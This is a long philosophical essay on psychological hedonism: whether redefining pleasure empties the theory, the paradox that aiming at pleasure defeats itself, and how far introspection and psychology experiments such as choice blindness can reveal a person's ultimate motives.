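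The point about redefinition is stronger than the point about contrasting words, because a claim about everything can be true even if nothing provides a contrast. Hauptli quotes J. L. Mackie, who suggested in a paper on the problem of evil that everything might be red, in which case we would not notice redness or have a word for it. The sentence "Everyone on this bus is under two metres tall" is clear whether or not anyone has ever been taller. To understand hedonism, we only need to know what an ultimate desire for something other than pleasure would be, and Williams's invented example of the man with his chimpanzees' tea party shows us that.

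Feinberg also argued that hedonists who take "pleasure" to mean satisfaction cannot state their view. If people desire only satisfaction, then the desires to be satisfied must themselves be desires for satisfaction, and so on without end. This would be a good objection to someone who thought people had no other desires, but hedonists allow for instrumental ones. Ruth may want a top-three place in the race because she ultimately wants to feel proud of herself. The regress ends there, because a top-three place is something other than satisfaction. So the claim that people ultimately want satisfaction has content if satisfaction is a feeling of contentment, but not if it only means getting what one wanted.

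### Numbers for a saint and a miser

The same change of meaning can look more scientific if we use numbers. Suppose a saint and a miser each have £300 and can give all of it to a shelter, give half, or keep it all. We ask each of them to rank the three options, then assign 3 to the option they rank first, 2 to the second and 1 to the last.

| Option | Saint | Miser |
|---|---|---|
| Give all of it | 3 | 1 |
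| Give half | 2 | 2 |
| Keep it | 1 | 3 |

If we call these numbers amounts of pleasure, the saint and the miser both choose the option that gives them the most pleasure. This was bound to happen, because we chose the numbers to match their preferences. We could do the same for any of the six ways to rank three options without ties. The method fails only if someone's preferences go round in a circle, for instance if he prefers giving all to giving half, giving half to keeping the money, and keeping the money to giving it all. The first number would then have to be greater than the second, the second greater than the third, and the third greater than the first, which is impossible.

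Being able to assign the numbers therefore shows that a person's preferences are orderly, but not what he wants or why. The numbers don't measure a feeling either, since 300, 2 and 1 would represent the saint's ranking just as well. Economists call such numbers utilities and can use them to predict choices without supposing that anyone feels anything. (One could call an AI system a "reward maximiser" in the same empty way, by choosing rewards to fit whatever it does.)

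The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes somebody else onto it to save himself. If acting in one's own interest just means doing what one most wants, the soldiers are equally selfish. The entry adds that this would not satisfy defenders of egoism, because they mean to offer a theory that observation could refute.

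To learn about people's motives, we need to measure how pleasant each person expects their own experience to be without inferring it from what they choose. This measure will often agree with their choices. LaFollette (1988) remarks in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* that we assume both Mother Teresa and the investor J. Paul Getty Jr. were satisfied with their work, and that each would have been miserable doing the other's. But pluralists expect that agreement too, since people tend to enjoy getting what they want.

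A case in which the two sets disagree would be more informative. Suppose the saint expects to feel best if she keeps the money, because she would spend it on a holiday and soon forget about the shelter. Her expected pleasure is then 1 for giving all of it, 2 for giving half and 3 for keeping it. If she still gives it all away, and not by mistake or from weakness of will, she ultimately wants something other than her own pleasure.

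### What each meaning of "pleasure" rules out

How much hedonists are claiming depends on what they mean by pleasure. If pleasure is a felt quality, hedonism implies that people ultimately want only to have experiences with that quality and to avoid experiences with the opposite one. Feinberg thought a narrow version, on which pleasure is a kind of bodily sensation, was testable but plainly false. He said he sometimes ate at an expensive restaurant for the taste but usually just wanted the steak and potatoes. He also found it incredible that the Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set fire to themselves and threw themselves onto German tanks were after pleasant sensations.

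A hedonist can avoid these counterexamples by counting relief and peace of mind as pleasures. The claim can still be tested, provided that people can recognise the quality that all pleasures share when they feel it. If they disagree about whether relief has anything in common with the taste of steak, it will be hard to tell whether a given case is an exception.

If pleasure is any experience that a person likes while having it, hedonism rules out less, because experiences that feel quite different can all count. It still implies that nobody ultimately wants anything outside their own experience. A saint's desire that strangers have a bed for the night would refute it, if the saint wants this for its own sake. So would a desire for an experience that one doesn't expect to like, such as wanting to feel ashamed of betraying a friend only because one deserves to.

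If pleasure is whatever a person prefers, hedonism rules out no motive. A saint's concern for strangers, a miser's love of money and a desire for a tea party in a cathedral all count as desires for pleasure. At most, evidence could show that someone's preferences are circular, which would not tell us what he was aiming at.

Testing hedonism does not require an exact definition of pleasure, and Garson is right to leave that definition to neuroscience. People could investigate heat long before they knew what it was because they had ways of telling that something was hot. Hedonists likewise need some sign of pleasure other than the choice they want to explain.

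### Whether the objection refutes hedonism

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea that a theory must be falsifiable to be credible has been heavily criticized, and an unfalsifiable theory might still be true. This helps a hedonist who believes in undetectable unconscious guilt, since such guilt may exist, but not one who has redefined pleasure as whatever moves people. The redefined claim is true, but it means only that people are moved by whatever moves them, which pluralists also accept.

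Sober and Wilson reply that any problem with testing hedonism also affects pluralism. A pluralist might say that the miser is secretly saving for a nephew and, if the nephew inherits nothing, say instead that the miser wanted his hoard to outlast him. In one respect pluralism is harder to refute than hedonism. It requires only that some people have some ultimate desires for things other than pleasure. One such desire would refute hedonism, but no number of pleasure-seekers could prove that there are no such desires. So pluralists shouldn't claim that their view is easier to falsify, but this is no reason to believe hedonism.

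The Internet Encyclopedia's most important reply is that egoism has a clear meaning, because a non-egoistic ultimate desire would refute it. The same is true of hedonism as long as "pleasure" keeps a fixed meaning. Garson could not find a case in which a person wants something without expecting any pleasure from it, but he thinks such a case would be decisive against hedonism. Slote also claimed in *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* that the question was "still an open empirical issue", however bad the philosophical arguments for egoism might be. Feinberg's charge is therefore best understood as a criticism of how some people defend hedonism, since it does not show that the view itself is empty.

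### Harman's dilemma

Sober and Wilson thought that neither psychological experiments nor philosophical arguments gave us grounds to reject hedonism, but that evolution was unlikely to have made us hedonists. Gilbert Harman (2000) objected in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?* that these two claims undermine each other. He points out that Sober and Wilson discuss the psychological evidence piece by piece. To show that hedonists could explain any psychological finding, they would need a general procedure for translating any account of a person's motives into a hedonist one. But such a procedure would also block their evolutionary argument.

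Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument depends on a difference in behaviour. They claim that parents who ultimately want their children to do well would look after them more reliably than parents who ultimately want only pleasure. If every account of motives can be translated into a hedonist one that fits the same behaviour, then there is also a hedonist account of an equally reliable parent. If some accounts cannot be translated this way, some possible finding would have no hedonist explanation, so Sober and Wilson have not shown that psychology cannot settle whether hedonism is true.

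Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, describes a parent who does whatever she believes is best for her children, but wants to do so only because of the warm feelings it brings and the guilt it spares her. Since she acts exactly as an altruistic parent would, Brunero argues, natural selection could not favour one over the other. If Sober and Wilson reply that her care would be less reliable, psychologists could presumably look for the difference in an experiment.

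Sober and Wilson can avoid this problem by claiming only that the experiments so far have not ruled out hedonism. Brunero quotes them as saying that it is "difficult" to get evidence that separates the two views, which is weaker than saying it is impossible. They could add that a small difference in reliability might matter over thousands of generations and still be too small to detect in a laboratory. If a hedonist parent neglected her child on one occasion in ten thousand when an altruistic parent would not, psychologists would probably not notice. But then the obstacle is the size of the difference, and Sober and Wilson can no longer say that hedonists will always have an explanation.

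The preference numbers provide a general procedure of the kind Harman describes, since we can assign numbers to the choices of any parent with orderly preferences and call those numbers pleasure. This would block the evolutionary argument, but only because hedonism would no longer be a claim about what parents want.

### What a hedonist has to say in advance

Brunero also argues that many appeals to hidden rewards don't describe motives, because, like reinforcement hedonism, they describe only what causes or sustains a desire. Suppose Barry wants his father to be healthy, and this desire gives him a warm feeling, though he has no belief about where the feeling comes from. A hedonist might say that Barry also wants to use his concern for his father as a way of feeling good. Brunero replies that a desire about one's own desires is always about oneself, so this explanation would make altruism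 impossible by definition.

Brunero may be right about Barry, but he underestimates how often people believe that helping will make them feel better. Lincoln believed something like this about the sow, and someone could save the piglets because of such a belief. A hedonist explanation that cites this belief describes a motive, and it may be true.

To make his claim testable, the hedonist has to name the pleasure or relief he thinks a person is after and give evidence of it other than the action itself. He also has to claim that the person, consciously or not, expected it and acted in order to get it, and say what the person would have done without that expectation. For example, he could say that Peter cleared the gutters to avoid feeling guilty, and that Peter would have stayed at home and watched the football if he had been convinced he would feel no guilt.

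If Peter would have gone out anyway, that explanation is wrong. The hedonist can propose another, such as the satisfaction of seeing the job done, but he has to make the same commitments about it. Sober and Wilson accept that experiments have already refuted some simple egoistic explanations of helping, but say more complex ones may survive. A hedonist who keeps proposing new pleasures can still be making claims about the world, as long as he is prepared to give up any explanation that turns out to be wrong.

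## The paradox of hedonism: whether aiming at pleasure defeats itself

The paradox of hedonism is the claim that people who aim at pleasure miss it. Mill came to believe this after a mental crisis. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so", he wrote in his *Autobiography* (1873). He said he had never given up the view that happiness is the goal of life, but he now thought that people reach it only by fixing their minds on something else, such as the happiness of others or some art or pursuit.

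Butler's view that pleasure depends on desires for other things had already suggested why aiming at pleasure might defeat itself. In the *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick calls this idea the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism", where egoistic hedonism is the principle that each person should seek his own greatest pleasure. He thought the danger was real but manageable. He considered the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting", because someone who wants as much pleasure as possible should to some extent put it out of sight. People do this easily in games, where a chess player who sat down to enjoy herself is soon trying only to win.

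Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, asks why aiming at pleasure should defeat itself when most other aims don't. We expect someone who ultimately cares about nothing but tennis to play better than someone who also cares about other things. There are at least three possible answers. Thinking about pleasure may spoil it, caring only for pleasure may shut people out of the best pleasures, and pursuing pleasure may raise expectations and so lead to disappointment. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

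### Thinking about pleasure may spoil it

A woman at a concert who keeps asking herself whether she is enjoying it hears less of the music. In their 2003 chapter *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that monitoring one's happiness distracts from the activity, dulls one's sense of its subtler pleasures, and invites comparison with some better state. They cite an earlier experiment by Cupchik and Leventhal in which people who scrutinised their own amusement at cartoons found the cartoons less funny.

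To test the idea, Schooler and colleagues played people Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, chosen because listeners might find it either pleasant or unpleasant. One group just listened. Another tried to feel as happy as possible, a third moved a slider to show how happy they were from moment to moment, and a fourth did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after, and adjusted a drawing of a face between a frown and a smile. Monitoring reduced happiness on both the rating scale and the face. Trying to be happy mainly lowered reported mood.

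The researchers called these results preliminary. They also noted that monitoring may only have made people's reports more accurate, since listeners who had not been monitoring their happiness might have assumed the music had made them happier. Anyone told to feel as happy as possible can also guess what the experiment is about.

Even if the effect is real, it need not trouble a hedonist much. Sidgwick thought that the conflict between thinking of one's own pleasure and being absorbed in something else was usually momentary, and that people get the most happiness from "a sort of alternating rhythm" of the two. The woman at the concert can want pleasure the whole time without thinking about it.

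### Caring only for pleasure may shut out the best pleasures

The philosopher Michael Stocker argued in 1976 that love, friendship and community are among the greatest sources of pleasure, and that people who do everything for their own pleasure cannot have them. Such people cannot act for a friend's sake, so they cannot really have a friend. Dietz cites psychological research suggesting that relationships matter more to happiness than almost anything else, but leaves open whether hedonists can form them.

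Dietz also develops Butler's idea into an explanation that would apply even to people who don't need friends. Suppose Oscar wants nothing for its own sake except his own pleasure. The argument assumes that a person is pleased only if there is something she wants for its own sake and believes to be the case. So Oscar can be pleased only if he believes that he is, has been or will be pleased. The argument also assumes that a rational person believes something only on evidence that it is true whether or not she comes to believe it. Oscar can't have such evidence if he understands his situation, because he knows that he will be pleased only if he believes it. He can't rely on tomorrow's pleasure either, since that would depend on another belief with the same problem, and because he will not live for ever, his beliefs can't keep depending on later pleasures.

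Oscar is like a patient who knows that her pill is a placebo that will cure her only if she believes it will. If he also wanted to run for its own sake, he could go for a run, see that he was running, and be pleased.

Dietz acknowledges that the argument's two assumptions are controversial. If pleasure is a felt quality, a hot bath could please Oscar whatever he wanted. Even if pleasure depends on wanting an experience while one is having it, Oscar might smell jasmine and want to go on smelling it. A hedonist can say that this is what wanting pleasure is. The argument then applies only to someone who wants pleasure in the abstract and never wants any particular pleasant experience, and there may be nobody like that.

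Dietz also offers a more modest version, in which much of people's pleasure happens to come from believing that things they want for their own sake have come about. This version is more plausible, but it makes the paradox a generalisation about human psychology rather than a consequence of what pleasure is.

### Pursuing pleasure may lead to disappointment

People are poor judges of what will make them happy. According to research that Dietz cites, they imagine how an event will feel when it happens and expect the feeling to last much longer than it does. Someone who moves to a bigger house to be happier may therefore choose badly and be disappointed when the pleasure fades.

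Schooler and colleagues asked 475 people before New Year's Eve 1999 how much they expected to enjoy the night, and afterwards how much they had enjoyed it. The night fell short of expectations for 83 per cent. On a ten-point scale, the average shortfall was 2.43 points for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small celebration, and 0.9 for those with no plans to celebrate.

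This doesn't show that the big parties were less fun. Someone who expects a nine and gets a seven is more disappointed than someone who expects a four and gets a four, but she had a better night. In the researchers' regression, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with a shortfall 0.82 points larger, which implies that actual enjoyment still rose by about 0.18 points. Better evidence for the paradox is that, among people who expected to enjoy the night equally, those who planned to spend more time on preparations enjoyed it less.

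Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, proposed that people who value happiness highly set a high standard for their own happiness and feel disappointed when they miss it. That disappointment makes them less happy, whereas students who are disappointed with their marks can still get good ones. The researchers expected this effect mainly in good circumstances, since in bad ones people can blame their situation.

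They first surveyed 59 women from the Denver area. Among women with little recent stress, those who valued happiness more had a worse balance of good and bad moods, were less satisfied with their lives and had more symptoms of depression. The associations were strong, with standardised coefficients of about 0.6 to 0.75 in size. Women under a lot of stress showed no such pattern. But unhappiness may make people value happiness more, and one of the seven questionnaire items was "I would like to be happier than I generally am", which unhappy people are more likely to endorse.

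The second study was an experiment that analysed data from 69 women. Some read a fake newspaper article claiming that happier people are more successful, healthy and popular, while others read a version about making accurate judgements instead of happiness. They then watched a film of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a husband losing his wife. Among those who saw the skater, the women who had read about happiness reported a worse balance of positive and negative feelings. They also liked two abstract shapes less, which the researchers used as an indirect measure of mood. They were more disappointed with how they felt (3.06 against 1.71 on a nine-point scale), and this statistically accounted for the difference in reported feelings. The article made no significant difference to women who saw the sad film.

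In a study by Mauss and colleagues, women who read about happiness tried harder to feel good during both films, but only those who saw the happy film felt worse afterward. The researchers concluded that the harm comes from judging one's feelings rather than from trying to improve them. However, only about 35 women saw the happy film, and the researchers warned that their evidence about disappointment was only suggestive of the mechanism.

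Later work supports their conclusion about judging one's feelings but revises the claim that valuing happiness is harmful. *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford, Mauss and colleagues, 2024) distinguished aspiring to happiness, or treating it as a very important goal, from being concerned about it, or judging how happy one is. The team used surveys, follow-ups and daily diaries in five samples totalling 1,815 people. Concern about happiness was associated with lower well-being, both at the time and later, but aspiring to happiness was not. The diaries suggested that concern was linked to lower well-being partly because people concerned about happiness felt bad about their own feelings during pleasant events.

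These results are correlational, so they don't show that concern about happiness makes people unhappy. But they make it harder to argue that wanting happiness is self-defeating, since a hedonist can want pleasure more than anything else without faulting how happy he feels on pleasant occasions.

### A self-defeating aim can still be someone's aim

Even if all three versions of the paradox are true, it does not follow that people ultimately want anything besides pleasure. A man may keep himself awake by trying to fall asleep, and we might advise him to get up and read a book, but he still wants to sleep.

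The paradox is mainly a reason to be careful about how one pursues pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* argues that the paradox works best as an objection to hedonism about well-being (prudential hedonism), and Dietz (2021) uses it against that view. Psychological hedonism is a claim only about what people want, so it could be true even if people want pleasure in a way that makes them miserable.

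The argument about Oscar applies only to people who are rational and know what they ultimately want. If everyone were like that, the fact that people are often pleased would suggest that they want things other than pleasure, since the argument implies that rational people who want only pleasure can never be pleased. But most psychological hedonists think that people are often wrong about what they ultimately want. A woman who mistakenly believes that she loves travel for its own sake can expect to enjoy her trip, because her mistake gives her the belief that Oscar lacks.

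The experiments also provide little evidence about ultimate desires. The fake article said that happiness brings success, health and popularity, so it may have led the women to want happiness as a means to these things. The researchers did not compare people who want only pleasure with people who also want something else.

### Whether the happiest people must care about other things

There is a more promising indirect argument from the paradox to pluralism.

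1. Some pleasures, such as those of close friendship, are available only to people who care about something other than their own pleasure for its own sake.
2. Some people have these pleasures.
3. So some people care about something other than their own pleasure for its own sake.

The conclusion follows, and hardly anyone would deny the second premise, but the first is harder to establish. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment by James Konow in which one participant divided resources between himself and others, and dividers who gave more away reported being happier. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?* that many studies have found that seeking pleasure does much less for people's happiness than seeking eudaimonic goods such as meaning and personal growth.

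But happy people may simply be more generous. And a psychological hedonist will say that people who seek meaning also want pleasure in the end and have found a better way to get it. The research compares people's conduct and the goals they report, so it can't show whether those goals are ultimate.

### The hedonist who adopts other aims

Sidgwick imagined a man who at first cares only about his own pleasure, then becomes convinced that he needs other desires to get the most of it. He can't simply decide to have them, but people commonly become interested in an end by working hard for it, so he could probably acquire them. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Railton calls a similar figure the sophisticated hedonist. This hedonist wants to lead the happiest life he can, but he doesn't think in terms of happiness when doing so would get in the way. He may do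 many things for their own sake or for other people's, but he would live differently if this were incompatible with leading the happiest life available to him.

Suppose Helen reads that people with close friends are happier, and decides to take an interest in her neighbour Edith. She drives Edith to appointments and asks about her grandchildren. A year later, Edith falls ill, and Helen is upset without thinking about her own happiness. She may still ultimately want only pleasure and have just stopped thinking about it. Or she may now want Edith to get well for Edith's sake, in which case psychological hedonism is false, even though Helen began as a hedonist.

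Helen's desire for Edith's recovery need not be instrumental, even though she took it up for its benefits and would try to get rid of it if it made her miserable. A desire is instrumental because of a belief about its object, which here is Edith's recovery, whereas Helen's belief was that caring about Edith would make her happy. Suppose Edith moved away and Helen could pay for her treatment without ever hearing the result. The treatment might do nothing for Helen's happiness, but if she cares about Edith for Edith's own sake, she will still have a motive to pay.

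Being willing to lose a desire doesn't make it instrumental. A woman in love with a man who treats her badly might gladly take a pill to stop loving him, but until she takes it, she may want him to be happy for his own sake.

A hedonist can say that Helen still organizes her life around pleasure, because she allows herself only those desires that she thinks will make her happy. That is a stronger claim than reinforcement hedonism, which doesn't require people to choose their desires. But Helen's policy has given her an ultimate desire for something other than her own pleasure, and psychological hedonism rules out any such desire.

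The hedonist should therefore say that Helen never came to care about Edith for Edith's sake, and that friendly habits and enjoyment of her company are enough to give her the pleasures of friendship. Stocker would deny that this is friendship, but it might be just as pleasant. None of the studies above settles whether it is. The hedonist can't explain most affection in this way, though, because few people befriend anyone as a plan for getting pleasure. As Sidgwick pointed out, everyone who starts to plan for happiness already has many impulses that are not desires for pleasure. The hedonist has to show that these were desires for pleasure all along, and the fact that acquiring new desires is useful doesn't show this.

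## How far introspection can reveal a person's ultimate motives

Helen could ask herself whether she cares about Edith for Edith's sake. Writers on both sides of the dispute have appealed to what people find when they do this. In 1725 the philosopher Francis Hutcheson wrote that an honest farmer will tell you that he looks after his children and "loves them without any design of good to himself". In 1751 Hume described a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then, when the child's death frees her from the work, dies of grief. He asked what interest of her own she could have had in view.

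Hutcheson relies on what the farmer would say about his own motives, and Hume on what anyone could see the mother do. Her death from grief after her child died is good evidence that she wasn't seeking an easier life, because the end of the nursing would then have been a relief. It is weaker evidence against hedonism, since a hedonist can say that she nursed the child to avoid that grief.

Hume also thought the burden of proof lay with his opponents. He argued that kindness and friendship seem real to everyone, so we should accept that they are until somebody shows they are forms of self-interest, and he thought every attempt to show this had failed. This is a fair starting point, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common sense is of limited use here, partly because people can cite it for either view. Sober and Wilson went further and said we have "no business taking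 common sense at face value" when testing an empirical hypothesis.

People also disagree about what they find when they look inward. The encyclopedia cites a 2001 article by Mercer as an example of someone reporting from introspection that all motives are egoistic. A pluralist can believe both Mercer and the farmer, since some people may want only their own good. A hedonist has to say that the farmer and everyone else who has sincerely said the same thing are mistaken.

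### Four questions Peter might be answering

Peter spent a wet Saturday clearing his neighbour's gutters, and he says sincerely that he did it for her. He might be answering any of four questions.

- What do I feel now? He is cold and cross.
- What do I want? He wants the gutters clear before she comes home, and he wants her to be all right.
- What caused my choice? It may have been the sight of the ambulance that morning, or the man across the road watching from his window.
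- Which of my desires are ultimate? He may want her to be all right for her own sake, or only because he would feel bad otherwise.

Some philosophers think that Peter has to interpret himself to know what he wants, although most people would trust him about this, and hardly anyone doubts that he can tell whether he is cold. According to the theory in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), people work out what they think from evidence, much as they work out what others think. The only difference is that they have extra evidence about themselves, such as their inner speech and visual imagery. On this view, Peter might learn that he is worried about his neighbour partly by noticing himself mutter that she will never manage that ladder.

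The question about ultimate desires is the hardest to answer, because wanting something for its own sake need not feel any different from wanting it as a means. To tell which he is doing, Peter has to ask whether he would still want his neighbour to be all right if he believed that his neighbour's being all right would make no difference to how he felt. He isn't in that situation, so he can't find the answer in anything he feels on the ladder.

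People can sometimes tell easily whether they want something only as a means to something else. A woman who sets her alarm for half past five knows that she wants it to ring only because of her train, since she doesn't want it to ring on Sundays, when she has no train to catch. Peter can't make a similar comparison to test his concern for his neighbour. He is relieved whenever he hears that she is well and worried whenever he hears that she isn't, so he has never been able to observe his concern without these feelings. He can imagine not having them, but then he is predicting what he would want, and he could be wrong. He also has to predict what he would want straight away, since on Garson's view even an ultimate desire fades in time without pleasure.

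### Stockings, bystanders and a job applicant

Psychology based purely on introspection had died out in the 1920s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and the best-known modern attack on introspection came half a century later. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. (This is not the Wilson who wrote with Sober.)

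In their most famous study, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson also described research on helping, which is closer to Peter's case. The psychologists Latané and Darley found that the more people witness an emergency, such as what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room, the less likely any one of them is to help. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants kept saying it had not. Other people, who heard the experiments described and were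 asked to predict their own behavior, also said the presence of others would make no difference. So people can be confidently wrong about whether they would help in circumstances they have only imagined, which is the kind of prediction Peter has to make.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked why they did something judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everybody else, rather than looking back at the process. To test this, Nisbett and his colleague Bellows had women read a file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five things in it, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each factor had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect each factor would have. In the table,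 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Quality rated | Women's reports and the actual effects | Women's reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy with clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women correctly reported what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but the outsiders guessed these influences correctly too. For the other three qualities, the women's reports had almost nothing to do with what had influenced them but still matched the outsiders' guesses.

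### What these experiments leave open

The correlations are rough because each compares group averages for only five factors, and they show little about what any one woman knew. Critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly cannot observe. A reanalysis of the job applicant experiment found clear evidence of the insight the two had denied.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen many of their cases because they expected people to be wrong. The factors they studied may have been only part of the cause, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And they asked people about a process only after it had finished, so the experiments didn't show that someone trained to pay attention could never observe it as it happened.

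There is also some evidence that people know how they weigh things. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which stockbrokers assessed shares and clinical psychologists diagnosed patients, and then stated how much weight they gave each piece of information. These stated weights differed seriously from the weights that best fitted their judgements, but nearly all the studies also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to training, since the professionals had learned rules about what should count and could have recited them beforehand. They propose also asking a stockbroker what weights his neighbour uses. If that answer predicted the stockbroker's own judgements as well as his report about himself did, the report would be no evidence of introspection. This is a good test, but they don't cite anyone who had tried it with stockbrokers.

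*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking case, makes the more basic criticism that researchers have confused introspecting on a decision with knowing what caused it. A shopper might be fully aware of comparing the stockings and choosing one pair without knowing that its position had influenced her.

This distinction protects much of what people ordinarily claim to know about themselves. The position of the stockings influenced the shopper's choice, but her motive was to pick out the best pair, and the study gives no reason to think she was wrong about that. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know their own feelings and plans better than observers do, and that someone may know whether he was pursuing a particular intention. If Peter says he wasn't trying to impress the man across the road, we should usually believe him.

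But the distinction doesn't help much with ultimate desires, because whether one desire depends on another is a question about causes. If introspection can reveal a decision without revealing its causes, it can reveal that Peter wants his neighbour to be all right without revealing whether that desire depends on a wish to avoid guilt.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to check people's explanations one at a time. The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three of these times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the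 photograph the participant had not chosen.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at once, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they reported only in a later interview, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. Making the faces less alike did not help people notice, but they noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked. In most cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong woman had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the woman they had actually chosen, such as her smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn face. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

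People in choice blindness experiments may notice more swaps than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong one eight times. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once. When the researchers later revealed the manipulation and showed them all the pairs, they correctly identified 84 per cent of the swaps, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Ten people had not mentioned any swaps, and nine of them said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Sackur and Reyes (2025) also found, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, that people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

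So choice blindness experiments probably exaggerate how little people know about their own choices, but that doesn't mean we can trust what people say about them. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing a picture they hadn't chosen, and if they had noticed the swap, they were playing along. An observer who heard only their explanations would have learned nothing true about their motives.

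Careful questioning may improve introspection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students. After one of each student's three swapped choices, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the student back through the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked how the student had chosen, never why, because people asked why tend to offer justifications. One student recalled looking at the whole face and then zooming in on the mouth, and another recalled imagining how the woman would react to a hello. Students detected 80 per cent of swaps after these interviews (20 of 25) and 33 per cent without them (16 of 48).

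The difference is large, but only eight of the 20 detections came when the student turned over the photograph. The other twelve came out in later questioning. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong, and half an hour spent recalling a face may simply improve a person's memory of it. The students showed that they could remember which face they had chosen, but a person can remember that without knowing why they chose it.

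An interview of this kind could still support the hedonist's explanation, since Peter might remember standing at his window and picturing himself lying awake with guilt. But the method recovers experiences from a particular moment, and a desire may affect what someone does without coming to mind. Even if Peter remembers no thought of guilt, he may have gone out to avoid feeling guilty.

### Why the usual mistake is a flattering one

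Peter has a motive to believe that he helped out of concern for his neighbour, whether or not he did. Most people think better of someone who helps out of concern than of someone who helps to keep a clear conscience, and Peter probably judges himself the same way. Petitmengin and colleagues note that people justify their decisions partly to convince others of their merits and so strengthen their self-esteem.

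They also describe how such justifications can relieve the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together, as when Aesop's fox, unable to reach the grapes, decides that they are sour. Suppose that Peter regards himself as a good neighbour but had barely spoken to this woman in the year before she went into hospital. He can keep his opinion of himself more easily if he decides that he has been concerned about her all along. He need not be lying, because people can adopt a reassuring explanation without noticing that it has replaced the true one.

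Some people err the other way and overstate their self-interest. In the story about the piglets, Lincoln gave the less flattering account of himself. Someone who prides himself on having no illusions, or who has just read Bentham, may see self-interest everywhere. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain their own behaviour by applying theories, a convinced egoist will apply egoism to himself, and his report may reflect his theory as much as the farmer's reflects the ordinary view of fathers. But most people have more to gain from thinking themselves kind than calculating, so on the whole we should expect them to overstate their concern for others.

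### What "I did it for her" is worth

Peter's statement is quite good evidence against the view that people knowingly calculate their own pleasure. If he had gone up the ladder as part of a plan to feel pleased with himself, he would probably know it. But most hedonists don't hold this view, and the statement is much weaker evidence against hedonists who appeal to unconscious motives.

How much a person's sincere report reveals about their ultimate motive depends on how often people would say the same thing if it were false. Suppose Peter helps his neighbour, and before he explains why, we think it equally likely that he ultimately wanted her to be all right and that he wanted only to avoid guilt. Suppose also that 95 out of 100 people with real concern would say "I did it for her", and that 80 out of 100 people who were only avoiding guilt would sincerely say it too. After Peter says it,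 the probability that his concern was real is 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or about 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent we started with. If only 30 out of 100 guilt-avoiders would say it, the probability is 95 ÷ (95 + 30), or 76 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the evidence about people's flattering explanations of their own behaviour suggests that the first pair is closer to the truth.

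A single true statement would refute hedonism, so collecting more statements would make up for this if people's mistakes were independent of one another. Some of the thousand farmers we asked would then be bound to be right. But if a hidden desire for pleasure lay behind all parental love, every farmer would be mistaken in the same way, and the thousandth statement would add very little to the first.

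The unreliability of such statements makes a person's motives uncertain, but it doesn't support hedonism, though hedonists sometimes treat it as if it did. If people who only wanted to avoid guilt were just as likely to say "I did it for her" as people with real concern, Peter's saying it would leave the probability at 50 per cent. The statement would count in favour of hedonism only if people who were just avoiding guilt were *more* likely to make it. That may be true of repeated claims of selflessness, but we have no reason to suspect it of every plain answer to a plain question.

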